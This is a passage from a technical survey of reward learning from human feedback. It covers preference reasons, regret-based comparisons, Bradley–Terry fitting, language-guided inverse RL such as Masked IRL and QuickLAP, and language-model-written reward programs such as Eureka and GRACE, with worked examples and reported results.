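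The penalty has two versions. The equality version squares the difference between the two trajectories' values of r⊥, which pushes them to be equal. The inequality version only pushes the difference in r∥ to be larger than the difference in r⊥, which suits comparisons where the trajectories also differ in other ways that matter. Both versions limit the share of the return from r∥ so that the encoder doesn't put everything in the reason's direction.

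The word "larger" doesn't tell the encoder which part of an image shows size. If the larger cube were always red, the encoder could represent redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still satisfy every requirement. ReCouPLe addresses this by training on several tasks that share a reason. If the larger cube is red in one task and blue in another, size is the simplest explanation that fits both. Reasons alone therefore wouldn't solve the original box example, because the colour never varies there.

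### Swapped colours and an unfamiliar task

The first experiment used ManiSkill, a robot simulator. Each scene had two cubes, and the robot had to pick, pull, place or push the larger one. During training, the larger cube was red for picking and pulling and blue for placing and pushing. For testing, Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours. The table shows how often each learned reward scored the better trajectory higher after the swap, averaged over the tasks. In the "states" columns, the learners received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers.

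| Method | States, two tasks | States, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, each task separately | 69% | 81% | 39% | 32% |
| Bradley–Terry, tasks together | 71% | 86% | 42% | 71% |
| Reasons without the split | 71% | 85% | 55% | 89% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 88% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 72% | 82% | 68% | 99% |

ReCouPLe helped most with images, where colour is easy to pick up. A Bradley–Terry reward trained only on images of pulling was right 5% of the time after the swap, so it was almost always choosing by colour. With state inputs and four training tasks, however, the equality version was only two percentage points better than training on the same tasks without reasons, and the inequality version was worse.

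The split matters more than the reasons. When Hwang and colleagues removed the penalty on r⊥, accuracy with states and two tasks fell from 87% to 73%, close to the result without reasons. Not every comparison needs a reason. The equality version was 78% accurate at picking with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons and 82% with reasons for all of them, while joint training without reasons was 60% accurate.

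The second experiment tested whether a learned reward transfers to a new task. In Meta-World, another simulator, Hwang and colleagues trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. They tested on picking and placing without a wall. The equality version was 66% accurate and the inequality version 63%, while both joint methods without the split were 55% accurate, barely better than chance. These differences are fairly uncertain because the new task had only 100 test comparisons, but policies trained on the rewards showed a similar pattern.

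A script supplied all the reasons. In ManiSkill, the main experiment used the same sentence every time, and it was always true. In Meta-World, the script broke the known reward into parts, such as grip and progress towards the goal, and picked one at random, favouring the parts in which the preferred trajectory was furthest ahead. These reasons could be wrong, because the script could still pick a part in which the preferred trajectory was behind.

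People's reasons may be less reliable. Someone may have three reasons and mention one, or give a sensible reason that had little to do with their choice. The equality version penalises any difference that the reason doesn't mention, so a wrong reason could do more harm than no reason. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. For now, the experiments show that accurate reasons can reduce causal confusion, but not that people would provide them. (Language can do a similar job for demonstrations, by marking which parts of the state to ignore.)

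### What people mean by "better"

A learner can also go wrong by misunderstanding what a comparison means. Most methods assume that people judge a snippet by its summed reward, or partial return. The alternative that Knox and colleagues tested against it is called regret, and it measures how much the snippet's decisions cost compared with the best possible ones. In a world without chance,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

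where V(s) is the best return available from state s. When chance is involved, regret counts the expected cost of each decision, so buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision if the ticket happens to win.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two snippets each start five steps from the goal and last two steps. The robot walks towards the goal in one and away from it in the other.

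| Snippet | Partial return | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

Someone who judges by partial return would be indifferent, while someone who judges by regret would prefer the first snippet with probability 0.98 under the Boltzmann model. Most people would probably prefer the first snippet too.

Regret fitted people's answers slightly better than partial return in the experiment. Fifty people learned the rules of a game about driving a delivery van and then made 1,812 comparisons. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because people could also answer that two snippets were equally good. The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when the sets of comparisons were small, but both models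 led to near-optimal policies when the sets were large.

They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return are not always enough. But this assumes the judge already knows what optimal behaviour looks like. A driver who wrongly thinks the bridge is faster than the tunnel will see no regret in taking the bridge. To surpass the demonstrator, comparing complete attempts from the same start is safer, because people can then judge the results without knowing the best decisions.

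### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a learner assumes people judge by partial return when they actually judge by regret, it infers the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each action's regret. In the example above, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, although both have a true reward of −1.

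If the learner gets these values exactly right, the mistake is harmless. The advantage is the true reward plus a shaping term, with V as the function h, so the optimal policy stays the same. The mistake also makes learning easier, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. This may be why methods that assume partial return often work well in practice.

Small errors can cause trouble, however, because comparing snippets doesn't determine whether a constant has been added to every step. If the learner infers 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away, the difference is still 2, but walking back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, so a robot that maximises its total reward would never finish. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest learned value in each state, which avoids this problem because the constant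 doesn't affect which action is highest. But advantages depend on the environment they came from. If a road closes, a driver following the old values may still head towards it, whereas the true reward could be used to plan a new route.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can try to bring people's answers closer to the model instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this in a similar delivery game. They first taught everyone the game's rewards, so the aim was to change how people compared snippets rather than what they valued.

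The first was to display each snippet's partial return or regret. In groups of about 40 people each, this moved answers towards the corresponding model (p < 0.01 for both). Displaying these values requires knowing the true reward, so the result only shows that people can be influenced.

The second was to train people to judge by partial return or regret, with ten people in each group. This also moved each group's answers towards the model it was taught (p < 0.01). Rewards learned from the regret group improved, but those learned from the partial-return group got worse, even though its answers fitted the assumed model better. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity that partial return leaves. When people trained in one game and answered questions about another, their answers moved towards partial return but not towards regret, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. Even so,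 untrained people were closer to the regret model than trained people were to partial return.

The third and easiest way was to change the question, which was tested with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the answers, though learned rewards improved with both new questions. In a version of the game that involved chance, another question meant to move people towards a different model moved them towards regret instead. Wording matters, but its effects are hard to predict, and these samples are small.

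### What Bradley–Terry fitting recovers

Sometimes no reward function fits people's answers under the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting then finds the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data.

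The result therefore depends on which pairs people compared. Suppose people prefer route A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of returns can produce this cycle. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the three routes equal returns and predicts 50% for every pair. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that people prefer A to C 84% of the time, although they actually do so 30% of the time.

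More data doesn't fix such errors. In a simulation where the Bradley–Terry model was wrong, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The fitted scores moved steadily towards the closest possible model, but the predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average. When the model was right, the error fell to 2.8 points.

They also say the model is right if the better and worse options in each pair come independently from two separate sources. This condition probably fails when someone writes the better answer by editing the worse one.

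Even when the model is right, learning is slow if the true scores are close together or the comparisons are poorly connected. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs reveal the differences between reward functions that matter in the test. It is zero in the box example because a reward for size and a reward for redness rank every compared pair the same way, but rank boxes differently once the colours change.

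Connectivity also helps explain results with real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models for a language model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, then tested them on UltraFeedback, which covers general requests. Two datasets that focus on safety had low connectivity to UltraFeedback, and models trained on them were 74% and 75% accurate. SHP had the highest connectivity, and training on it gave 78% accuracy, despite smaller differences between the learned scores. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger differences between scores.

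## How does an instruction narrow the rewards that fit a demonstration?

In the three-route example, once the driver has said that petrol stations don't matter, the choice of A leaves an arc of about 37 degrees of possible weights. If the driver also says that a scenic stretch is worth 0.8 of a fast one, only two opposite directions for the weights fit what the driver said. The choice of A rules out the direction in which the driver dislikes both kinds of road.

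These sentences give different kinds of information. "Petrol stations don't matter" indicates which features count, much like the reasons attached to comparisons. "A scenic stretch is worth 0.8 of a fast one" describes the reward itself. Language can also name a goal, as in "take me to the station". Many sentences give more than one kind of information. For example, "Stay away from the laptop" picks out a feature and gives the sign of its weight.

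### Naming the goal

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) trained a single reward function for many simulated household tasks. A neural network takes a command, such as "go to the cup", together with what a robot sees in four directions, and produces a reward. They fitted the network to demonstrations of all the training tasks at once, using maximum entropy IRL. Sharing the network across houses reduces ambiguity. In one house, a reward for being in the kitchen may explain every trip to the fruit bowl, but it doesn't explain the trips in a house where the bowl is in the living room.

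The experiments used 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with commands generated from a fixed template and ten optimal demonstrations per training task. In houses outside the training set, policies based on the learned reward succeeded in 36.4% of tasks. A cloned policy given the same commands succeeded in 8.5%, and policies based on a network fitted directly to the true rewards succeeded in 65.7%.

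These results depend on an exact planner that knew the layout of each new house. When a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had to find the goal by trial and error, the learned reward led to success in 8.0% of tasks, and the network fitted to the true rewards did little better, at 9.2%. So the reward transferred to new houses better than the policy did, but the robot still had to solve the planning problem. Some commands were ambiguous, for instance in a house with two beds, and the method could not resolve them.

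### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared instructions, which say what to do, with descriptions, which say what something is worth. They modelled a guide who knows the value of every mushroom and advises a tourist. The guide sees the first patch the tourist will visit but not the later ones. If the tourist will visit H patches, the value of a piece of advice is

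U = (1/H) × U_now + (1 − 1/H) × U_later

where U_now is the reward the tourist can expect in the first patch, and U_later is the average expected reward in a random patch. The guide usually picks the advice with the highest U, following the Boltzmann model.

In one game, a green mushroom is worth 2 points, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and plain mushrooms keep the value of their color. That makes nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch contains three mushrooms. Suppose the first patch has a spotted red (worth 1), a plain red (0) and a spotted blue (−1). The guide can say "take the spotted red one" or "green is worth 2".

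The instruction earns 1 point in the first patch. Only a third of random patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and a tourist who finds none picks at random, so the instruction's U_later is 0.25. The description doesn't help in the first patch, where a random pick earns 0 points on average. But about three quarters of random patches contain a green mushroom, and if the tourist takes a green one whenever possible, the description's U_later is 1.29.

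| Patches visited | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

The instruction is better when the tourist will visit one patch, and the description is better when the tourist will visit four. For two patches, they are nearly tied. In an online experiment, 99 people played the guide and gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They mostly chose instructions for one patch and descriptions for two or four.

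An instruction can still reveal something about the reward if the listener accounts for why the guide chose it. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that uses Bayes' rule to infer both the reward and H from the advice. Given people's advice, it averaged 0.94 points in random patches, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the advice literally and a best possible score of 1.75. All of the gain came from instructions, which became worth 0.42 points more, while descriptions became worth 0.07 points less. A listener that always assumed H = 1 averaged only 0.83, because it inferred too little from advice that people meant for later patches.

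Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, applied the same reasoning to booking flights. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" picks out one flight, but it also suggests a general preference for JetBlue. Their model inferred rewards more accurately than a method that turned the words into an action and then applied IRL to it. People also mix praise, complaints and commands. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) handles this by splitting each remark into a sentiment and the features it is about, so "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" becomes negative sentiment about the kitchen.

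### Marking what matters

Most people could say that it matters whether a coffee cup is near their laptop, but few could put a number on how much they dislike it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of information about what matters to train a reward from demonstrations with instructions attached. Its robot arm hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The arm's state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the gripper, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

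A language model (GPT-4o) reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and marks each number 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't. For "stay away from the laptop", the correct mask has a 1 for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and a 0 for everything else. A neural network then learns a reward from the state and the instruction, as in the method of Fu and colleagues, but with an extra term in the loss:

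total loss = IRL loss + λ × masking loss

To calculate the masking loss, the algorithm takes a state from a demonstration and adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one of the numbers marked 0. It records how much the predicted reward changes, ignoring the sign. It repeats this for each of the other numbers marked 0 and adds up the changes.

For example, suppose a state has only three numbers: distance from the laptop, height above the table and distance from the person. The state is (0.4, 0.3, 0.8) and the mask is (1, 0, 0). If the network currently computes the reward as 2s₁ + s₂ − 0.5s₃, the reward is 0.7.

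| Number changed | Noise | New state | New reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 0.6 | (0.4, 0.9, 0.8) | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance from the person | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.3, 1.0) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The masking loss is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and it would be zero for a reward of 2s₁ alone. Both rewards might explain a demonstration in which someone lifts the mug high over the laptop, but the masking loss favours the one that ignores height.

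### Why a penalty tolerates mistakes

The masking loss penalizes the network for using a number marked 0 but still allows it to. A simpler method would set every such number to zero before it reaches the network. Then, if the language model wrongly marked the distance from the laptop as irrelevant, the network couldn't learn from that distance, however strong the evidence in the demonstrations that it matters.

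Suppose a person can put the mug in one of two places and picks the one that is a unit farther from the laptop 95% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the best-fitting weight on distance from the laptop is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Noise between 0 and 1 averages ½, so for a linear reward a wrong mask adds λ/2 times the weight to the loss. If λ = 1 and the mask is wrong in a fifth of the demonstrations, the best weight falls to 1.7, which still gives the farther place a probability of 85%. If masked features were deleted instead, the two places would have the same reward whenever the mask was wrong, so each would have a probability of 50%.

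The penalty doesn't help if the mask is wrong in all the demonstrations. The best weight in this example is then zero, just as with deletion. A larger λ also lowers the share of wrong masks that the method can tolerate. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and λ = 1 on a physical robot. Their reward is a neural network shared across many instructions, so the figures in this example don't carry over directly to their method.

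Another advantage of the penalty is that the trained network needs only a state and an instruction, according to the *Masked IRL* project page. A method that deletes numbers needs a new mask from the language model for each new instruction, and any of those masks could be wrong.

### Away from what?

People often leave out part of an instruction. "Stay away" could mean away from the table, the laptop or the person. Hwang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. The idea builds on *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, in which Peng, Li and colleagues used such contrasts to find features missing from a robot's list.

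Suppose the shortest path passes 10 cm from the laptop and 60 cm from the person, and the demonstration passes 35 cm from the laptop and 58 cm from the person. Only the distance from the laptop is larger in the demonstration, so "stay away" probably means "stay away from the laptop". A second language model (GPT-5) makes this comparison. It receives the command and both paths, each as 21 time steps of 19 numbers, and returns one or two clarified commands. If it returns two, the demonstration is added to the training data twice, once with each command. GPT-4o then makes masks from the clarified commands.

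The comparison works only if the shortest path passes close to what the demonstrator wants the robot to avoid. If that path already stays far from the person, someone who wants the robot to avoid the person has no reason to deviate from it, and the demonstration leaves "stay away" as vague as before. If the laptop is next to the person, a detour may avoid both, so it may not show what "stay away" refers to.

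### Results in simulation

Hwang and colleagues defined five features for the handover task: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the mug is upright. Each feature could have a weight of 1, −1 or 0. Excluding the case where all five weights are zero leaves 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. They trained on 40 of these and then fine-tuned the networks on 30 new ones. Their measure, the win rate, is how often the learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories.

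The experiments compared Masked IRL with deletion and with a version that received the instruction but no mask, as in the work of Fu and colleagues. Masked IRL did as well as or better than the version without masks, whether the masks came from GPT-4o or from the true preferences. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* puts the gain at up to 15%. To reach a win rate similar to Masked IRL's, the version without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and deletion up to a third more. Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference.

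Deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o, especially with many demonstrations. This fits the argument for a penalty. However, the only figures on mask accuracy come from the tests with ambiguous commands, where GPT-4o never missed a relevant number when the instruction was clear. The damaging mistakes probably came from instructions that mentioned several features.

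The tests with ambiguous commands covered six simple preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some commands left out the object ("stay close") and others named only the object ("table"). The clarified commands included the right one 76.4% of the time. The results table gives the masks' precision (the share of numbers marked relevant that really were) and recall (the share of relevant numbers that the mask included).

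| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying the commands mainly stopped the language model from marking too much as relevant. It slightly lowered recall, although the paper's caption describes an improvement on every measure. On new preferences, clarified commands improved the win rate of all three methods. Masked IRL with clarified commands had a 21.4% higher win rate than the version without masks and with ambiguous commands, but that figure combines the effects of masking and clarification. Hwang and colleagues trained the rewards using the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which a user without the right answers couldn't identify.

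### Results on a physical robot

For each of 50 preferences, two experts guided a physical arm by hand through two demonstrations in each of 12 arrangements of objects, giving 1,200 demonstrations in all. Hwang and colleagues then tested the learned rewards on new preferences. For each reward, they took the trajectory it scored highest in a fixed set and measured its regret, meaning how much less true reward it earned than the best trajectory in the set. Compared with the version without masks, regret was 44.8% lower with masks from GPT-4o and 59.4% lower with perfect masks, so better masks would still help. The rewards learned with masks also changed less when noise was added to irrelevant numbers, but the masking loss trains them to do this.

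These results show that the method works with real movements, but not that it works with ordinary users, because the only two demonstrators were experts following preferences they had been given.

The simulated tests also make instructions look more complete than they usually are, because every feature left out of the true preference really was irrelevant. Someone who says "stay away from the laptop" normally also wants the coffee to stay in the cup, but the correct mask for that instruction marks the gripper's rotation as irrelevant. The masking loss would then discourage the reward from depending on whether the cup is upright, even if every demonstration kept it upright. MIT AeroAstro presents the method as useful when people leave crucial details unsaid. The method is useful for "stay away", where the missing word can be recovered from the demonstration, but its usefulness is less clear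 for wishes that the instruction doesn't mention.

### Features that aren't on the list

A mask can only select from the numbers already in the robot's state. If the state doesn't include the position of a phone on the table, no mask can make the robot avoid the phone.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which edits the list of features used in the reward. When someone says "don't spill coffee on my laptop", a language model can add the distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronic devices, and remove features that no longer matter. The model writes a short program to compute each new feature, and demonstrations then set the features' weights.

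In seven small navigation tests, where the worst path scored 0 and the best scored 1, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1. A method that only masked features from a long starting list scored 1 when the task required only masking, 0.70 when a feature was too narrow, and 0.43 when the robot needed both a new feature and a mask. In a study with 12 people who typed corrections for a simulated arm, participants rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than masking alone (p = 0.031) or adding features alone (p = 0.006). The researchers chose the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

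FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and its developers acknowledge that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A stronger language model would probably make fewer mistakes about spilled coffee, but it could not infer from common sense that someone likes their cup on top of an old laptop, so the robot has to ask. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) lets the language model question the person when it is unsure which features matter. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot explains in words which features the demonstrations have left uncertain and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and a user study, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random ones.

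### When the words and the demonstration disagree

Masked IRL treats each instruction as a correct label for its demonstration. If someone says "stay away from the laptop" while steering the mug towards it, the IRL loss trains the network to treat "stay away" as "approach". The prompt for clarifying commands doesn't prevent this, because it requires one or two commands as output and gives the language model no way to report a contradiction.

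Wrong labels can be hard to notice. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, point out that a video of a robot competently closing an oven looks fine even if it is labelled "open the oven". Their method compares each demonstration with similar ones, separately for each camera and for the robot's own movements, and flags it if most of the similar ones have a different label. They deliberately mislabelled 30% of 2,980 real demonstrations with bottles and mugs, and the method suggested the right replacement for 97.9% of the wrong labels it found. They used the corrected data to train policies rather than rewards, but the check comes before training, so it could also be used when learning rewards. It needs many demonstrations of each task, so it can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference when one person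 gives an odd instruction.

Another option is to give the words and the behaviour separate weights as evidence. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, do this for a robot that someone corrects by pushing it while speaking. For each feature, the robot changes its weight by

(σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, μ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the words, σ² is the uncertainty of that inference, and Λ is how strongly the robot's current weight resists change. Suppose Λ = 1, the words suggest raising the weight on distance from traffic cones by 2 (μ = 2), and the push moves the car slightly closer to them (ΔΦ = −0.5). If the words are clear, such as "Stay away from the cones" (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by 1.8. If they are vague, such as "stay away!" next to a cone and a puddle (σ² = 10), the weight falls by 0.3,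 the same direction the push alone would move it.

Fifteen non-experts tried QuickLAP in a driving simulator with a steering wheel. They ranked it above learning from the wheel alone (p = 0.022) and above a version that left the push out of the formula (p = 0.048). QuickLAP also learned more accurate weights than either alternative. But the language model estimates how clear the words are, and the method assumes that this estimate is reasonably well calibrated.

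### Mistakes in the demonstration

Masked IRL assumes that demonstrations follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so it still needs people to choose better trajectories more often than worse ones. But an instruction can correct some habits. The driver who always takes the bridge, although the tunnel is faster, might say "only speed matters". The learner then considers only speed, so it takes the tunnel, as it did with D-REX.

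That works because the habit depends on a feature that the instruction rules out. The mask does not remove errors in the feature that matters. Someone who finds a robot arm hard to steer may accidentally swing it wide of the table and say "stay away", meaning from the laptop. The accident differs from the shortest path in the same way a deliberate detour would, so the language model may infer that the person wants to avoid the table.

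## Can a language model write the reward function or make the comparisons?

In Masked IRL, a language model chooses which parts of the state matter, and demonstrations then determine the reward. A language model can also do more, by writing the whole reward function as a program or by comparing attempts in place of a person. How well the resulting reward reflects what someone wants depends on the evidence the model receives.

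### Programs written from a description

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a short task description and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on each. *Eureka* then scored the policies with the benchmark's own measure of success, and GPT-4 revised the program whose policy scored highest. After five rounds, the programs outperformed rewards written by human experts in 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

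*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses comments from a person who watches videos of the trained policy to revise reward programs written by a language model. A program meant to make a four-legged robot lie down made it lie the wrong way up, and one comment was enough to correct this. Without comments, the programs did about as well as expert-written rewards, or better, in 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

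Neither method infers anything from behaviour. Eureka also needs a measure of success, so someone must already have specified the goal, and the program only makes that goal easier to learn. Recent work has mostly improved the search for programs. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), an agent studies all earlier results and decides what to try next, which takes fewer training runs than a fixed search procedure. In *InterEvolve* (2026), a language model turns a request into a list of checks before the search begins. The checks don't change during the search, so the agent can't make the task easier by rewriting them, but any misreading of the request also goes uncorrected.

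*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model one expert trajectory as well as a description. The model writes reward functions as programs, and the method ranks them by how well they agree with the expert, without training a policy on each.

### How GRACE infers a program from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, asked whether a language model could infer the reward from demonstrations without a task description. Their method has four steps:

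1. A language model looks at expert trajectories and writes a first set of programs. Each should give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to negative states, which at first come from random behaviour.
2. Each program gets a fitness score for how well it separates the two groups.
3. The algorithm picks programs, favouring those with high scores, and asks the model to rewrite them. The prompt includes the code, some states that the program misjudged and the rewards it gave them. The best programs survive to the next round.
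4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the best program. The policy's trajectories join the negative states, and the search continues.

The fitness score comes from adversarial IRL (AIRL):

fitness = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over negative states

D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π)

Here r is the program's reward for a state, and π is the probability that the current policy takes the action recorded in that state. D is the estimated probability that the state came from the expert, so a perfect program would have a fitness of 0.

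For example, suppose a person shows a robot how to put a mug on a shelf that is 100 cm high, and the model writes this program:

```python
def reward(state):
    if state.mug_height >= 100:
        return 2
    return -2
```

| State | Group | Mug height | Gripper | Reward before repair | Reward after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the shelf | Expert | 100 cm | Open | 2 | 2 |
| Mug on the table | Negative | 75 cm | Open | −2 | −2 |
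| Mug held above the shelf | Negative | 110 cm | Closed | 2 | −2 |

If π is ½ for every state, the program's fitness is −1.56. The prompt for the next version includes the third state and its reward of 2, and the model adds a condition:

```python
def reward(state):
    if state.mug_height >= 100 and state.gripper_open:
        return 2
    return -2
```

The fitness rises to −0.31, but the new program would also reward the robot for throwing the mug into the air. This flaw can't be detected from the three states, but a policy trained on the program might learn to exploit it. Its trajectory would then become a negative example and prompt another repair.

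### GRACE's results

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four simulated robots, with ten rounds of new negative examples. The table compares GRACE's average returns over five runs with those of GAIL and AIRL, which use neural networks.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
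| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE clearly beat GAIL with 10 trajectories on every robot. With 200, GAIL came close on Hopper, Walker and Ant, where the remaining gaps are mostly within the variation between runs. On Humanoid, GAIL and AIRL did better than GRACE once they had 200 trajectories. Sapora and colleagues suggest that language models do poorly with the long lists of numbers that describe this robot's state. GRACE also needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task, so it uses fewer demonstrations but more computation.

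BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". GRACE did better with eight expert trajectories per level than GAIL did with 2,000 on 16 of 20 levels, and tied on the other four. A single reward program for many levels led to a 92% success rate, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL. However, GRACE had an advantage over GAIL because its programs read the exact type and colour of the object in each cell, while GAIL's reward model worked from images.

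GRACE did better than the true reward in seven levels. The largest gap was in a level that required opening a door in a given location (100% against 39%). BabyAI gives its true reward only for finishing a level, whereas GRACE's programs can also reward getting closer to the goal.

The last test used the Clock app in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. GRACE learned to recognise a set timer, a paused stopwatch and a running stopwatch from 8 to 12 demonstrations each. Its programs separated expert states from negative ones perfectly, even in recordings held back for testing. But the negative trajectories came from other apps, such as the calculator, so a program could reject many of them just by checking for the Clock app. Sapora and colleagues also trained policies on the programs, but show the results only as training curves averaged over the three tasks.

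### Reading the code

A person can read a reward program before a robot acts on it. GRACE's timer program, for example, gives the full reward as soon as the digits match the requested time, even if nobody has started the timer. That is fine for testing whether a robot can enter a time, but someone boiling an egg needs the timer to run. Changing the program to require this would take a line or two of code.

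The program for Hopper is harder to understand. It is a list of bonuses and penalties on numbered entries of the state. Its largest bonus is for positive values of the sixth entry, and a reader would have to know that this entry is forward speed in the standard version of the task. The language model also labelled one line as a bonus for negative values of the first entry, when the line is a penalty. With all the terms for that entry added up, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of 1 lowers it by 2. A careful reader can find this mistake, which would be much harder to find in a neural network, but someone who trusted the label would be misled.

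Requirements missing from a reward program are harder to spot than mistakes in it. In a BabyAI level where the agent must open two doors in order, GRACE often wrote programs that ignored the order. In another, where the agent must move two balls into each other's rooms, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. This is ordinary reward ambiguity, because the recordings never showed the doors opening in the wrong order. Sapora and colleagues point out that a suitable negative example would fix such errors, but a person or another system would have to supply it.

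### What the model already knows

The timer program can read "5 minutes", "1h 05m 20s" and several other formats, and it ignores times of day such as 12:30 PM. Some of this probably came from the model's general knowledge rather than from a dozen demonstrations, and that knowledge is a large part of why GRACE needs so few demonstrations.

This knowledge acts like the prior in Bayesian IRL, except that it is hidden. Although the program that GRACE chooses is readable, there is no way to list the alternatives that the model treated as unlikely, or to explain why it did.

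The model may also have seen the benchmark during training, so Sapora and colleagues designed three new BabyAI levels. Two were too hard to be informative, since success rates were 0% and 9% even with the true reward. In the third, the agent had to open the door that matched the colour of a key. It succeeded 35% of the time with GRACE's reward, 79% with the true reward and 20% with GAIL. One level is little evidence, but GRACE did much worse on it, relative to the true reward, than on nearly all the public levels.

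The experiments also made the goal easier to infer. In BabyAI, GRACE counted only the last state of each demonstration as an expert state, which reveals that the demonstration ends at the goal. The experiments also supplied the instruction for the multi-level program and the timer program, so the demonstrations didn't have to convey the whole goal.

### The expert is still assumed to be right

GRACE's fitness score measures how well a program separates the expert's states from others, whether or not the expert chose well. Suppose a driver can take a tunnel or a slower bridge, and the negative examples come from a driver who picks at random. If the expert takes the tunnel three times in four, the score is highest when the program gives the tunnel a reward of log 0.75 and the bridge a reward of log 0.25, the logs of the expert's probabilities of taking each road. Rawat and Rust used the same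 reward as an example of a perfect fit that explains nothing. A policy that maximises this reward always takes the tunnel, so it corrects the expert's occasional mistake of taking the bridge.

But if the expert always takes the bridge, tunnels appear only among the negative examples, and a program that penalises them scores best. The repair step can even make the program worse. Suppose the language model correctly infers that the driver wants to save time, and writes a program that rewards taking the faster road. GRACE then gives it the tunnel states as errors to fix.

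The search for new negative examples has a similar problem. GRACE adds the learner's trajectories to the negative examples even when the learner has outperformed the expert. LEOPARD also ranks such trajectories below the demonstrations.

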